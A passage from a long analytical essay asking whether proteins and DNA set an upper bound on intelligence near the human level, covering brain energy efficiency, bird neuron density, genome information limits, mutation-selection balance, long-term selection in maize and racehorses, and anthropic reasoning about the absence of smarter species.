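A nerve fibre is more like Cannell's chain than a metal wire is, because channels have to rebuild the pulse as it travels. But no law of physics requires them to do so every nanometre. In a fibre insulated with myelin, they rebuild it only at gaps in the insulation, which can be about a millimetre apart. Cannell himself cites an estimate that these fibres, which living brains already contain, use only about twice the Landauer limit per nanometre. That is less than a tenth of what he treats as the minimum for reliable wiring.

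Byrnes and DaemonicSigil were among four winners of a prize for the best contributions to the debate. The organiser, a self-described layman, had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but he wrote in *brain efficiency cannell prize contest award ceremony* that the wiring model now seemed "likely invalid". He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain design were sensible.

Nobody has settled how little energy and time a device needs to erase a bit reliably, or how much precision a synapse needs. Cannell's distinction is still useful for living brains, because no known neuron recovers the energy of its signals, and a brain that did would need something very different from ions flowing through pores. The Landauer limit alone is therefore too generous a guide to what proteins can do, while Cannell's estimate relies on many assumptions about how neurons work now. Even his estimate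 leaves room for up to a tenfold improvement.

### Efficient brains and intelligent brains

If Cannell is right that the brain gets nearly as much computation as possible out of every joule, that would limit what a brain can do with 20 watts, but not how many watts it can use. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post noted that our ancestors' food supply and the size of the birth canal determined how much energy the brain uses. Doubling the brain's power from 20 watts to 40 would take a little over 400 kilocalories a day, which is about how much more energy humans already use than chimpanzees.

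Efficiency is a poor measure of intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes ways to report how much a system achieves per joule, but explicitly does not offer them as a score for intelligence. A commenter on the prize announcement similarly argued that a million synaptic events have no fixed result comparable to the million correct answers a computer returns when it does a million multiplications a second. Even if each synaptic event used the least possible energy, the brain as a whole could still solve a problem wastefully.

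Some people are much better than others at mathematics or learning languages, even though their brains use similar amounts of energy and contain the same kinds of protein. Cannell attributes these differences to small variations in the brain combined with very different experience. If so, better teaching or a slightly different brain can improve thinking a good deal without making synapses more energy-efficient.

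Another commenter asked whether a brain like ours but three times larger would be better than several ordinary ones. It could hold a more complicated thought all at once, while a person has to break the thought into pieces and may miss how they fit together. Cannell doubted that limits on this kind of memory hold people back much, and thought it would be better to use the same energy to run a smaller brain faster. The commenter replied that any number of chimpanzees thinking at high speed would be worse at science than one human. Cannell answered that language made the difference, by letting each person learn from those who came before, and that a larger brain would not necessarily bring another change as important.

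Cannell may be right about that, but a species could be more intelligent than humans just by learning faster or reasoning better, without any change as important as language. He accepts that larger networks can learn more and gain new skills, so his argument gives no reason to doubt that a larger brain could be better than ours.

### Better parts in other animals

Proteins may also allow better parts than those in a mammal's brain, and birds are the clearest example. *Bird brains* reports that Olkowicz and colleagues found about twice as many neurons in parrots and songbirds (which include crows) as in primates with brains of similar size. The birds also had a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain, the part most responsible for learning and planning. *Bird brains* suggests that the need to stay light enough to fly favoured small, closely packed neurons.

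*Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* used the same data to compare the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, with the cerebellum. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. Birds therefore differ from mammals in the distribution of neurons across the brain as well as in neuron density.

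If a human-sized brain could be packed as tightly as a parrot's, it would hold about twice as many neurons. Or the same number would fit into half the space, and signals would travel about 21 percent less far. But a macaw's brain is only about a seventieth the size of ours, and we don't know whether such tight packing would work in a much larger brain, which needs more long fibres. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds may need more neurons for the same computation because they lack the mammalian neurons that send long fibres within the cortex. The comparison still shows that proteins allow neurons to be packed more tightly than they are in primates.

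The case for other parts is weaker. Most neurons communicate by releasing a chemical, which takes time to cross the gap and act on the next cell. Electrical synapses are faster because current flows through channels that join the two cells. But a direct connection can't easily amplify a weak signal or turn an exciting signal into an inhibiting one. It may also need thick fibres. *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons* describes a model of a tadpole's brainstem in which electrical connections between fibres failed when the fibres were thinner than 0.3 micrometres. The model was based on little data about such thin fibres, so the exact figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, a brain wired this way would need fibres with about nine times the cross-section of the thinnest usable ones.

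Myelin is already a very good material for long connections. According to *Making BREAD*, it saves space and time, and it reduces energy use because an insulated fibre needs few channels along most of its length. Some shrimps have fibres insulated by a fluid-filled space instead, and their signals reportedly travel at up to 200 metres a second, compared with about 120 in the fastest human nerves. But these fibres are more than 100 micrometres wide including the sheath, so a brain could hold very few of them.

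### Old limits and recent intelligence

If materials had stopped human intelligence from rising, we would expect the brain's parts to be close to their physical limits, and no animal to have better ones. The thinnest fibres and the voltage sensing of channels fit the first prediction well. Energy use fits it only if we accept most of Cannell's assumptions. Birds don't fit the second prediction, at least in how densely their neurons are packed.

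Timing is a more serious problem for this explanation. Rodents have the same kinds of channel as humans, and their thinnest fibres are just as close to the noise limit. Faisal and Laughlin report that the limit matches the anatomy of many species. Brains have therefore probably been working close to it since long before there were any apes, yet a small early mammal still had descendants as intelligent as chimpanzees and humans. Those descendants became more intelligent because they had more neurons, arranged differently, rather than quieter channels. Noise in proteins can explain why nerve fibres stopped getting thinner, but it doesn't particularly explain why intelligence would stop at the human level.

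## Limits from DNA: storage, mutation and inherited variation

Even if proteins allow a better brain than ours, it can evolve only if DNA can carry the instructions for building it. The genome might be too small to hold them, or mutations might damage them faster than selection can remove the damage. Or people might already have nearly the best combination of genes.

### No room for a wiring diagram

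DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, so each position holds 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, so it can hold at most:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

A human brain has at least 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would fill about 450 terabytes. That is nearly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

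*Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) argues that the genome must contain rules for growing circuits, and that these rules must fit through a "genomic bottleneck", the limited amount of information the genome can pass between generations. A rule such as "connect to nearby cells of this type" takes up little space but can determine billions of connections. The researchers compressed the connections of several artificial neural networks by orders of magnitude, then rebuilt the networks from the compressed versions. Before any training, some of the rebuilt networks did almost as well as fully trained ones.

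The bottleneck limits what an animal can do without learning, though even a newborn foal can walk within hours. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever ways of learning. But intelligence depends on learning. People learn subjects such as algebra from information they take in through their senses over decades, and none of that information has to fit into their DNA. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning gets around the limit on how fast information can enter the genome, although learning has a related limit of its own.

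Better learning doesn't necessarily require longer instructions either. Neurons come from cells that divide many times before birth, so a small genetic change that added one more round of division might double the number of neurons. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about one DNA position in 100, according to *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014). That is about 31 million positions, or less than 8 megabytes, and many of the differences probably have no effect.

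DNA can also hold far more than 775 megabytes. The lungfish genome is 60 times larger than ours (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020, *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*). A lack of storage space is therefore unlikely to be what keeps intelligence at the human level.

### The balance between mutation and selection

A larger genome helps only if selection can keep it accurate. Each child is born with about 70 to 150 new mutations, according to *The Case for Junk DNA*. Most do nothing, but a few are harmful. Selection removes harmful variants from a population because their carriers have fewer children. At mutation-selection balance, selection removes these variants as fast as mutation adds them.

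Suppose that harmful mutations hit a particular position with probability *u* in each generation. People with two damaged copies have a fraction *s* fewer children, and people with one have half that disadvantage. The balance is then at:

share of copies with the damage = 2*u* ÷ *s*

If *u* is 5 in a billion and *s* is 1 percent, one copy in a million has the damage. If *s* is 0.01 percent, the damage is 100 times more common but does a hundredth as much harm to each carrier. The total harm to the population is the same, which biologists sometimes summarise as "one mutation, one death".

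Each additional DNA position where a mutation would be harmful adds to the total harm, so there may be a limit to how many such positions a genome can have. According to an older argument, a population can survive only about one new harmful mutation per person per generation, which would mean that at most 1 percent of the genome is essential. *The Case for Junk DNA* cites later estimates of 2.1 to 10 harmful mutations and puts the maximum at about 10 percent.

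### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate the limit more directly. If two parents have 16 children and only two of those children reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight. He counted this as 3 bits of selection, because one in eight is three halvings. For mammals, he estimated about 1 bit per generation. Copying errors affect about one base in 10^8 per generation. If each death removes only one mutation, selection can protect at most about 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes of information.

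His own computer simulation did not produce this limit, and he added a note saying the calculation had failed. The reason, according to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, is that one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals who fail to reproduce tend to carry the most.

If individuals carry *N* harmful mutations on average, the standard deviation of that number is about √*N*. When *N* is 100, removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by about 8. When *N* is 10,000, the same number of deaths lowers it by about 80. Selection can therefore offset more new mutations in a larger genome.

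A genome with *G* useful bases gains *G* × 10^-8 mutations per generation, and selection can remove up to roughly √*G*. These are equal when *G* is about 10^16. Even if no more than 1 percent of the bases could be wrong, the limit would be around 10^14, more than 30,000 times the size of the human genome. These figures assume random mating and perfect selection, so they are much too generous for real animals. But they show that the mutation rate alone doesn't lead to a limit of 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes.

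The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that a genome could, in principle, also get round the limit by using an error-correcting code, in which some genes make up for damage to others. He thought it unlikely that evolution had produced one, and noted that a code that worked too well would also suppress useful mutations.

Aaronson also pointed out that if Yudkowsky were right, no organism would have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. Humans probably have more. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues cite estimates that selection protects 3 to 15 percent of our genome, or about 23 to 116 megabytes.

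### The person with no harmful mutations

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues found a different problem with the usual argument about mutation. It compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, and nobody like that will ever exist. If 10 percent of the genome matters, that person would need to have 24 times as many children as average, which is impossible. With *s* at 1 percent, their formula gives the average person about 640 harmful variants, and even the luckiest of a billion people about 510.

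| Share of the genome that matters | Children of a mutation-free person, relative to average | Children of the fittest of a billion people, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 79 trillion | 7.4 |

One team concluded that mutation is unlikely to set a low limit on how much of the genome can be functional, though this depends on how harmful the typical mutation is. *The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors* reports simulations by another team that support this conclusion. The simulated people competed with one another instead of facing a fixed standard, and the population survived even with 10 to 100 new harmful mutations per person.

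There may also be a limit on how fast selection can add useful information. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, revisits his 1995 result that the information behind any one part of an organism typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation. Even at one bit per generation, selection would have added only 25 kilobytes in the 200,000 or so generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Such a slow rate would support the explanation that too little time has passed for a more intelligent species to evolve, but it wouldn't limit how intelligent a species could eventually become.

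Worden's limit is probably too strict. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) showed that limits of this kind apply when selection is strong. When selection is weak, the same variation in fitness can yield up to *N* times as much information, where *N* is the population size. The paper also reports a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 variable positions in their DNA. Each position would have had the better version half the time by chance, and weak selection raised this to about two thirds. That is a small change at any one position but a very large one in the trait that all 1,000 affected.

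Even a strict limit on useful DNA would not explain why intelligence stopped at the human level. Yudkowsky thought that animals had probably reached the limit hundreds of millions of years ago and had since been replacing old genetic information with new. If so, human intelligence evolved under that limit.

Mutation probably keeps people less intelligent than the present design of the brain allows. If everyone carries hundreds of slightly harmful variants, some of them must affect the brain.

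### People far above the average

About one person in 740 scores above 145 on an IQ test, three standard deviations above the average of 100, so the average person is not at a hard limit on intelligence.

Such differences matter outside the tests. Hsu describes a study that followed children who had scored in the top 1 percent by age 13. Those in the top 0.01 percent were much more likely than those near the bottom of the group to earn a doctorate, publish research or obtain a patent.

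Genes seem to explain a large part of the variation in IQ. Hsu gives a correlation of 0.77 between the IQs of identical twins raised apart, compared with 0.05 for unrelated children raised in the same family. Most people in such studies had a reasonably good upbringing, and genes explain less of the variation where some children are malnourished or get little schooling.

Very intelligent people have human brains made of the same proteins as everyone else's, so average human intelligence can't be at a hard limit or even a design limit. There could still be a limit just above the most intelligent people. It might make people's scores bunch up below it, but we couldn't see this in IQ scores, because test designers scale them to fit a bell curve.

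### Maize that kept responding

Plant and animal breeders have often pushed a trait far beyond its original range. They predict how fast it will change with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the average of the chosen parents is above the population average. Heritability is the share of the variation due to additive genetic effects. The response is how much the population average changes in the next generation.

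In 1896 Cyril Hopkins of the University of Illinois began to breed maize for more or less oil, usually by planting seed from about one ear in five. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that the original kernels contained 47 grams of oil per kilogram. In the first nine generations of the high-oil line, heritability was 0.50 and the average rose by 2.2 grams per generation. The chosen ears must therefore have been about 4.4 grams above average:

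2.2 = 0.50 × 4.4

By generation 61, the maize lines bred for high and low oil content differed by 34 times the standard deviation of the original population, and both were outside the range found in maize not bred for oil. After 100 generations, the high-oil line averaged 224 grams of oil per kilogram of grain, nearly five times the original average. It was still responding to selection after 106 generations.

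Dudley thinks the main reason is that dozens of genes affect oil content and the versions that increase it were initially rare. Hardly any plant in the original field could have had most of those versions. Heritability later fell to 0.08, but oil content kept rising by about 1.6 grams per generation. Ears in the high-oil line had come to differ more from one another, so breeders could choose parents further above the average.

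The low-oil line stopped responding to selection after generation 76. Its oil content was already down to 1.01 percent in 1949, according to Maize News Letter's *Illinois chemical strains*, and could not fall below zero.

Growing conditions also affect the response to selection. In a related line that breeders selected for protein, the response rose from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per generation after they began using nitrogen fertiliser. A trait can therefore respond slowly because of poor nutrition, even when the genes would allow much more change.

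### Racehorses that seemed to have stopped

Before 2015, several studies had concluded that thoroughbreds were at or near their maximum speed. Sharman and Wilson (2015), in *Racehorses are getting faster*, found that winning speeds in Britain's top races rose quickly until 1910 and then hardly changed until 1975.

But racehorse speeds rose again after 1975. Between 1997 and 2012, the winners of top sprint races became about 0.11 percent faster each year. That took more than a second off a six-furlong race, enough for a lead of over seven horse lengths. Winners of top long-distance races showed no clear improvement.

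Some of these changes were not genetic. The rapid rise before 1910 coincided with a change in jockeys' posture. *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses* (Sharman and Wilson, 2023) used family trees and 692,534 race times to separate the effect of breeding from other causes. It reports that horses were still improving genetically at every distance, by about 0.05 percent a year in sprints and much less in long races. *Demographic change and selection patterns in thoroughbred racing horses* reports 47 regions of the genome that seem to have changed since the early twentieth century, although it used DNA from only two horses of that period.

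Selection for speed in racehorses is weaker than it looks. Breeders also care about sale prices and fashionable parents, and the rules forbid artificial insemination. The heritability of speed is only about 0.12 in sprints and 0.07 in long races, and a generation takes more than nine years. Faster horses may also be more prone to injury.

| Trait | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| High oil in maize | Still rising after 106 generations | Many genes, with helpful versions uncommon at first |
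| Low oil in maize | Stopped after generation 76 | Almost no oil left to remove |
| Speed in sprints | Rising slowly | Low heritability and fairly weak selection |
| Speed in top long-distance races | Roughly flat | Weak selection or a real limit |

The best sign of a limit is that a trait stops responding while breeders keep choosing extreme parents, as happened when Illinois maize was selected for low oil. A plateau under weak selection is much harder to interpret, and selection on human intelligence has never been nearly as strong as selection on Illinois maize. Even the rise that Akbari and colleagues found in ancient DNA was less than one standard deviation of a genetic score over 10,000 years.

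### Combining the variants people already have

Hsu argues that existing human genetic variants could combine to produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He supposes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, with equal effects that add up. One standard deviation then corresponds to roughly √10,000 = 100 variants. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu places about six standard deviations above average, would have had about 600 more helpful variants than the average person. Someone with nearly all the helpful variants could be about 100 standard deviations above average.

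That figure ignores how common the variants are. In another example in Hsu's notes, the harmful version of each variant has a frequency of 10 percent, so the average person carries 1,000 of them. The standard deviation is then about √1,000, and a person with none would be above average by:

1,000 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 32 standard deviations

If genes explain half the variation in intelligence, this would be about 22 standard deviations of measured intelligence, which is still far above von Neumann's level.

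We would not expect such a person to have ever lived, even if nothing about brains rules one out. The chance of having none of the 10,000 harmful versions is 0.9^10,000, or about one in 10^458. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and the most intelligent person in a group that size would probably be a little under seven standard deviations above average.

Hsu admits his estimate of 10,000 variants is uncertain. It came from comparing the DNA of several thousand people, and the random noise was somewhat larger than the effect he was trying to measure. With only 1,000 variants, the same calculation would give 10 standard deviations instead of 32.

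### Would the gains survive?

Many variants affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. As oil in the Illinois maize rose from 161 to 224 grams per kilogram, starch fell from 435 to 336. The guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts and shorter lives. A person with every variant that raises intelligence might also be infertile or seriously ill. This would be less of a problem if most variants that lower intelligence were simply harmful mutations, because removing them would probably improve health as well. In Hsu's data, the variants that lower intelligence appear to be mostly the rarer versions, as we would expect if selection had been removing them.

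The effects might also stop adding up. An extra 22 standard deviations of height would make a man about 3.3 metres tall. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk, because a larger body gains weight faster than its bones gain strength. Hsu argues that genetic effects on intelligence are roughly additive because harmful variants are uncommon, so few people have any particular pair that interacts. That is a good reason to expect additive effects among living people, but researchers measure the effect of replacing one harmful variant in someone who still has about 999 others. Replacing the last one might do much less.

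Interactions between genes don't always stop a trait from responding to selection. When breeders crossed the high-oil and low-oil maize, the offspring had less oil than the average of the two parents, which suggests that the genes interact. Yet selection kept raising oil content in the high-oil line for a century. A variant that had no effect in the original plants may become useful once other genes have changed, so interactions can sometimes prolong the response.

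Some genetic variants associated with high intelligence may not cause it. Parents who pass on these variants may also give their children more books or better schools. Sharman and Wilson found a similar problem in racehorses, because well-bred horses tend to go to good trainers. When they didn't account for trainers, the estimated heritability of sprint speed rose from 0.124 to 0.244. Combining human variants on the basis of such associations would probably raise intelligence less than predicted. Misleading associations make the helpful variants harder to identify, but they don't mean that there are few of them.

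Nobody knows how much of Hsu's predicted gain would remain after accounting for these objections. Even a third of it would be about seven standard deviations, slightly more than we would expect of the most intelligent person who has ever lived. A species with that average would be far more intelligent than humans, and it would need no new mutations.

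## Whether the fact sets an upper bound

In any group of species, one has to be the most intelligent unless there is a tie. The absence of a species far more intelligent than humans therefore doesn't rule out producing one by combining gene variants people already carry. Similarly, the African elephant is the heaviest land animal alive, at about 6 tonnes, but heavier land animals are possible, since the largest dinosaurs weighed more than 50 tonnes.

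The absence of a smarter species would be better evidence of a limit if several species were nearly tied as the most intelligent, if intelligence had stopped rising long ago, or if many lineages had had a good chance of overtaking humans and none had done so.

### How probable is the fact under each explanation?

We can use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly the absence of any known species more intelligent than humans supports an upper bound on what proteins and DNA could build. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

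Suppose we start by giving each of the four explanations a probability of 25 percent. A visitor then lands on a random planet with animals and finds nothing more intelligent than a human. If there is a hard limit at the human level, this result was certain. If evolution only needs time, some planets of the same age would probably have got further, so the visitor might have given this result a probability of only 50 percent.

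Only a sufficiently intelligent species can ask the question, so humans are not in the visitor's position. The first species to build a civilisation could find a smarter one in only two ways. A smarter species could have evolved since the civilisation began, but 12,000 years is far too short for that. Or one could have existed already without building a civilisation, perhaps because it lived in the sea and had no hands. In the third column below, the chance of this is between 1 and 4 percent, unless a limit rules it out. All the percentages in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

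| Explanation | Chance that a visitor to a random planet finds nothing smarter | Chance that the first species to ask finds nothing smarter | Probability of the explanation after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit at the human level | 100% | 100% | 25.5% |
| Fitness optimum | 80% | 99% | 25.3% |
| Chance | 90% | 97% | 24.7% |
| Too little time | 50% | 96% | 24.5% |

The probability of a hard limit after asking is:

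1.00 ÷ (1.00 + 0.99 + 0.97 + 0.96) ≈ 25.5 percent

For the visitor, the same calculation would raise the probability of a hard limit from 25 to 31 percent, with a likelihood ratio of 2 between a limit and too little time. For the species asking the question, the ratio is 1.04, so it learns almost nothing about the reason from finding that no species is smarter.

This calculation takes the existence of an observer for granted, which not everyone accepts. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules using a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads but had only a 1 percent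 chance of it after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours tails, because a hundred times as many people would then exist. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The calculation above follows the self-sampling assumption. Suppose we use the other rule, and that human-level species would evolve on only a thousandth as many planets if the chance explanation is right. That explanation would then lose nearly all its probability, and the probability of a hard limit would rise to about 34 percent. But the probability that there has been too little time would rise almost as much, and the ratio of the two probabilities would still be 1.04, as long as human-level species evolve equally often under both explanations.

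A ratio close to 1 is no evidence against a limit either. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes this point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), an article about machine intelligence. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is near a limit, but also little reason why any limit must be far above it.

### More lineages or more time

The fact would become informative if many lineages had been able to overtake humans without building a civilisation first. Suppose there were *k* of them, and that with nothing in the way, each had a chance *r* of succeeding by now. The chance that none succeeded is:

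(1 − *r*)^*k*

| Lineages (*k*) | Chance for each (*r*) | Chance that none succeeded | Likelihood ratio in favour of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 96% | 1.04 |
| 6 | 10% | 53% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% | about 190 |

Earth seems to be closer to the first two rows than to the last. Apes, elephants, dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses make about half a dozen groups, and most animals don't seem to have been evolving towards larger brains. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) looked at 1,504 mammal species and, after allowing for body size, found a long-term trend towards larger brains in only three orders: rodents, carnivores and primates. The trend was strongest in primates, whose brains grew along more than 80 percent of the branches of their family tree. The orders that contain elephants and dolphins showed no such trend.

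Even if fifty lineages had failed to overtake humans, that would not by itself point to a hard limit. The ratio of 190 compares a hard limit with the case where nothing holds the lineages back. But none would have overtaken humans either if each had stopped at the level of intelligence that maximized its own fitness.

The absence of a smarter species would also be stronger evidence of a limit if it lasted longer. Suppose that without a limit, a clearly smarter species would evolve about once every 5 million years, from humans or another lineage. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then *e*^(−*t*/5,000,000). After 12,000 years this chance is 99.8 percent, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a limit is 1.002. The ratio would be 2.7 after 5 million years and about 55 after 20 million.

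Waiting 20 million years would test the timing explanation well, but it would not distinguish a hard limit from a fitness optimum, since either could stop intelligence from rising over that period. A civilisation might also prevent rivals from evolving, and then only its own descendants would provide evidence.

### The crowding test

If there is a limit on intelligence, we would expect several lineages to be close together just beneath it, provided that they had time to get there, because the fastest would stop at the limit while slower ones caught up. If chance or a civilisation threshold explains the human position, we would expect one species far ahead of the rest.

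If several species shared the highest level of intelligence, that would be good evidence that something stops lineages there. Finding only one species at the top is weaker evidence against a limit, because that species may be the only one to have reached it. If humans have no close rival, a limit at the human level can't have stopped the other animals, but it could still have stopped humans.

Judged by behaviour, humans are far more intelligent than any other species, and the other clever animals may be close to one another in intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that put elephants on a level with great apes, and they describe a crow called Betty that bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. But nobody has a good way to rank crows against elephants, so we can't be sure how close these animals are.

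If several lineages have reached about the same level of intelligence, something may have stopped them all there. An article by James Miles in Philosophy Now calls this level a ceiling and attributes it to group life. Miles thinks that cleverer primates can hold together only in small groups because they are better at cheating one another, and that this limits how much intelligence is useful. But inferring a limit from such clustering 5 million years ago would have put it at about the level of a chimpanzee, and one of these primate lineages later became human. Lineages can also cluster at a level because it is best for their fitness, or because each has reached a design limit.

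Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to take design limits seriously. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but programmers can't easily adapt it to other tasks. Similarly, a crow's brain might solve problems well but be hard for evolution to extend.

In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to interpret a planet with several clever animals and one human-level species, none of which requires a limit near the human level. Human-level intelligence might evolve fairly easily. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human might be very improbable. Or the common ancestor of all these animals might, by great luck, have had a kind of brain that was easy to extend.

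Extinction makes the test harder to apply, since the gap below humans may exist partly because our relatives died out. If the Neanderthals had survived and were about as intelligent as *Homo sapiens*, there would be two species at the top instead of one, though two closely related species with similar ways of life would hardly be a cluster.

### Do brain measurements show a ceiling?

Brain size seems to level off in large animals. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, compared brain and body mass in 4,679 species, from insects to whales. Biologists usually draw this relationship as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms for a sperm whale. Its brain actually weighs about 7.8 kilograms. A curve that flattens as bodies get larger predicts about 7, and the same curve fits nearly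 all the groups in the study.

Baker called the flattening a "curious ceiling" in *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolutionary trend* (2024), and said that something prevents brains from getting too big in the largest animals. She left open whether this is because very large brains are too demanding to maintain.

Venditti and colleagues tested some possible reasons why the curve flattens. In 104 mammal species, a measure of how directly the parts of the brain connect did not explain the curve. Grey matter and white matter both followed a curve, which the researchers would not have expected if the thickness or insulation of nerve fibres were the cause. In 572 species, energy use at rest helped predict brain size, but accounting for it did not remove the curve. These tests are preliminary, but they don't support the idea that wiring causes the flattening.

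Baker's team later found a similar pattern within species. They looked at 376 vertebrate species with measurements of at least ten individuals, and found that brain mass rose less steeply with body mass within larger species than within smaller ones. When they accounted for this, the curve between species disappeared. Nobody yet knows what causes the pattern within species.

A limit on brain mass in whales would not be a limit on intelligence. Human brains are far smaller than the largest an animal can have, and far larger than expected for our body size. On the branch leading to humans, brain size relative to body size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals, and there is no sign that the primate trend was slowing toward a limit.

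Counts of cortical neurons match the pattern in behaviour more closely, unless the higher estimate for pilot whales is correct. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* notes that the human brain is anatomically very similar to other primates' brains. Anatomical measurements may therefore miss whatever separates us from chimpanzees, and could also miss a crowd or a gap elsewhere. The crowding test therefore depends on behaviour, which is clear evidence about humans but not about the order of the animals below them.

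### What each explanation predicts

Since all four explanations predict that humans will find no smarter species, we need other predictions to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Other lineages | Human intelligence before farming | If selection for intelligence became strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | No earlier species with a lasting civilisation | Still rising, or only just level | It would rise |
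| Chance | Different obstacles at different levels, perhaps with one lineage far ahead | No clear prediction | It would rise, unless it needed a rare mutation |
| Fitness optimum | Each species at a level that suits its way of life | Level, until conditions changed | It would rise, with costs to health or fertility |
| Hard limit at the human level | A crowd at the top, if several lineages had time to reach it | Level, with no later rise | It would not rise |

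The last column gives the clearest test. A breeding experiment with people would be wrong and would take centuries, so the evidence has to be indirect. The wide variation among living people suggests that average intelligence would respond to strong selection, as oil content did in maize. More than one explanation can be true. For example, chance could explain why dolphins did not become as intelligent as humans, and a fitness optimum could explain why human intelligence stopped increasing.

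### Evolved, evolvable and buildable

An upper bound could apply to what evolution has produced so far, to what it could ever produce, or to what people could deliberately build from proteins and DNA. These three limits may be far apart. Breeders in Illinois used ordinary maize genes to produce plants with more oil than natural selection ever had. Genetic engineers could in principle go further, because they don't have to wait for a useful variant to appear.

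Miles thinks even intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100, because natural selection stops acting on intelligence once culture holds large groups together. The rise in genetic scores linked to intelligence over the last 10,000 years makes that doubtful. Even if he is right, breeding or engineering could take the place of natural selection, so his argument doesn't establish a limit on what proteins and DNA could build.

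To conclude that nothing better can be built because evolution stopped here, we have to assume that evolution would have found a better brain if one were possible. Yudkowsky (1996) made a version of this assumption in *Algernon's Law*, where he proposed that any simple, major improvement to human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. The name comes from a short story in which surgery makes a mouse brilliant for a short time.

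In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this idea into a question, the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if a change to the human body would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved that way? They think the question deserves an answer because evolution has made systems far more complicated than anything engineers can design. If there is no good answer, the supposed improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer: changed tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

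### Changed tradeoffs

A larger or more active brain may have harmed hunter-gatherers more than it helped them, but it may be a net benefit now. Food is easier to get in rich countries, and a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal can be born by caesarean section. Growing more slowly after birth is also much less risky for a child than it once was. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that the benefits of slightly more brain growth before birth, or a slightly longer period of growth afterwards, might now outweigh the drawbacks.

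The uses of intelligence have changed too. Hunter-gatherers had no writing or algebra, so selection never acted directly on those abilities. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might make people much better at writing and algebra, but perhaps worse at smelling or finding their way. That loss could have killed a hunter-gatherer, but it would matter little to most people today.

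This kind of answer needs a known tradeoff. The tradeoff is less clear for drugs that keep people awake, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore advise more caution about reducing sleep than about using more calories.

### Differing goals

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people may want intelligence for other reasons. In Iceland and Britain, people with genetic scores that predict more education have recently had fewer children. If some of the genetic variants behind these scores improve thinking, a couple might want them for their child and not mind if the child later chose to have a smaller family. Evolution would have removed those variants even though they work.

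This is value discordance, but we still need to look for a drawback. If a pill improves memory and we can't think why a better memory would have reduced fitness, we may have missed something serious. The 2021 chapter cites the mice with improved memory that were also more sensitive to pain. Hills and Hertwig's argument about tradeoffs within the mind is a similar reason for caution.

### Evolutionary restrictions

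Some improvements would have helped even our ancestors, but evolution could not make them or had not yet done so. The 2021 chapter's example is silicon chips that help neurons compute. No animal could have evolved them, but this is not evidence of how good a brain made of proteins could be. Two other limits on evolution are more relevant to living matter.

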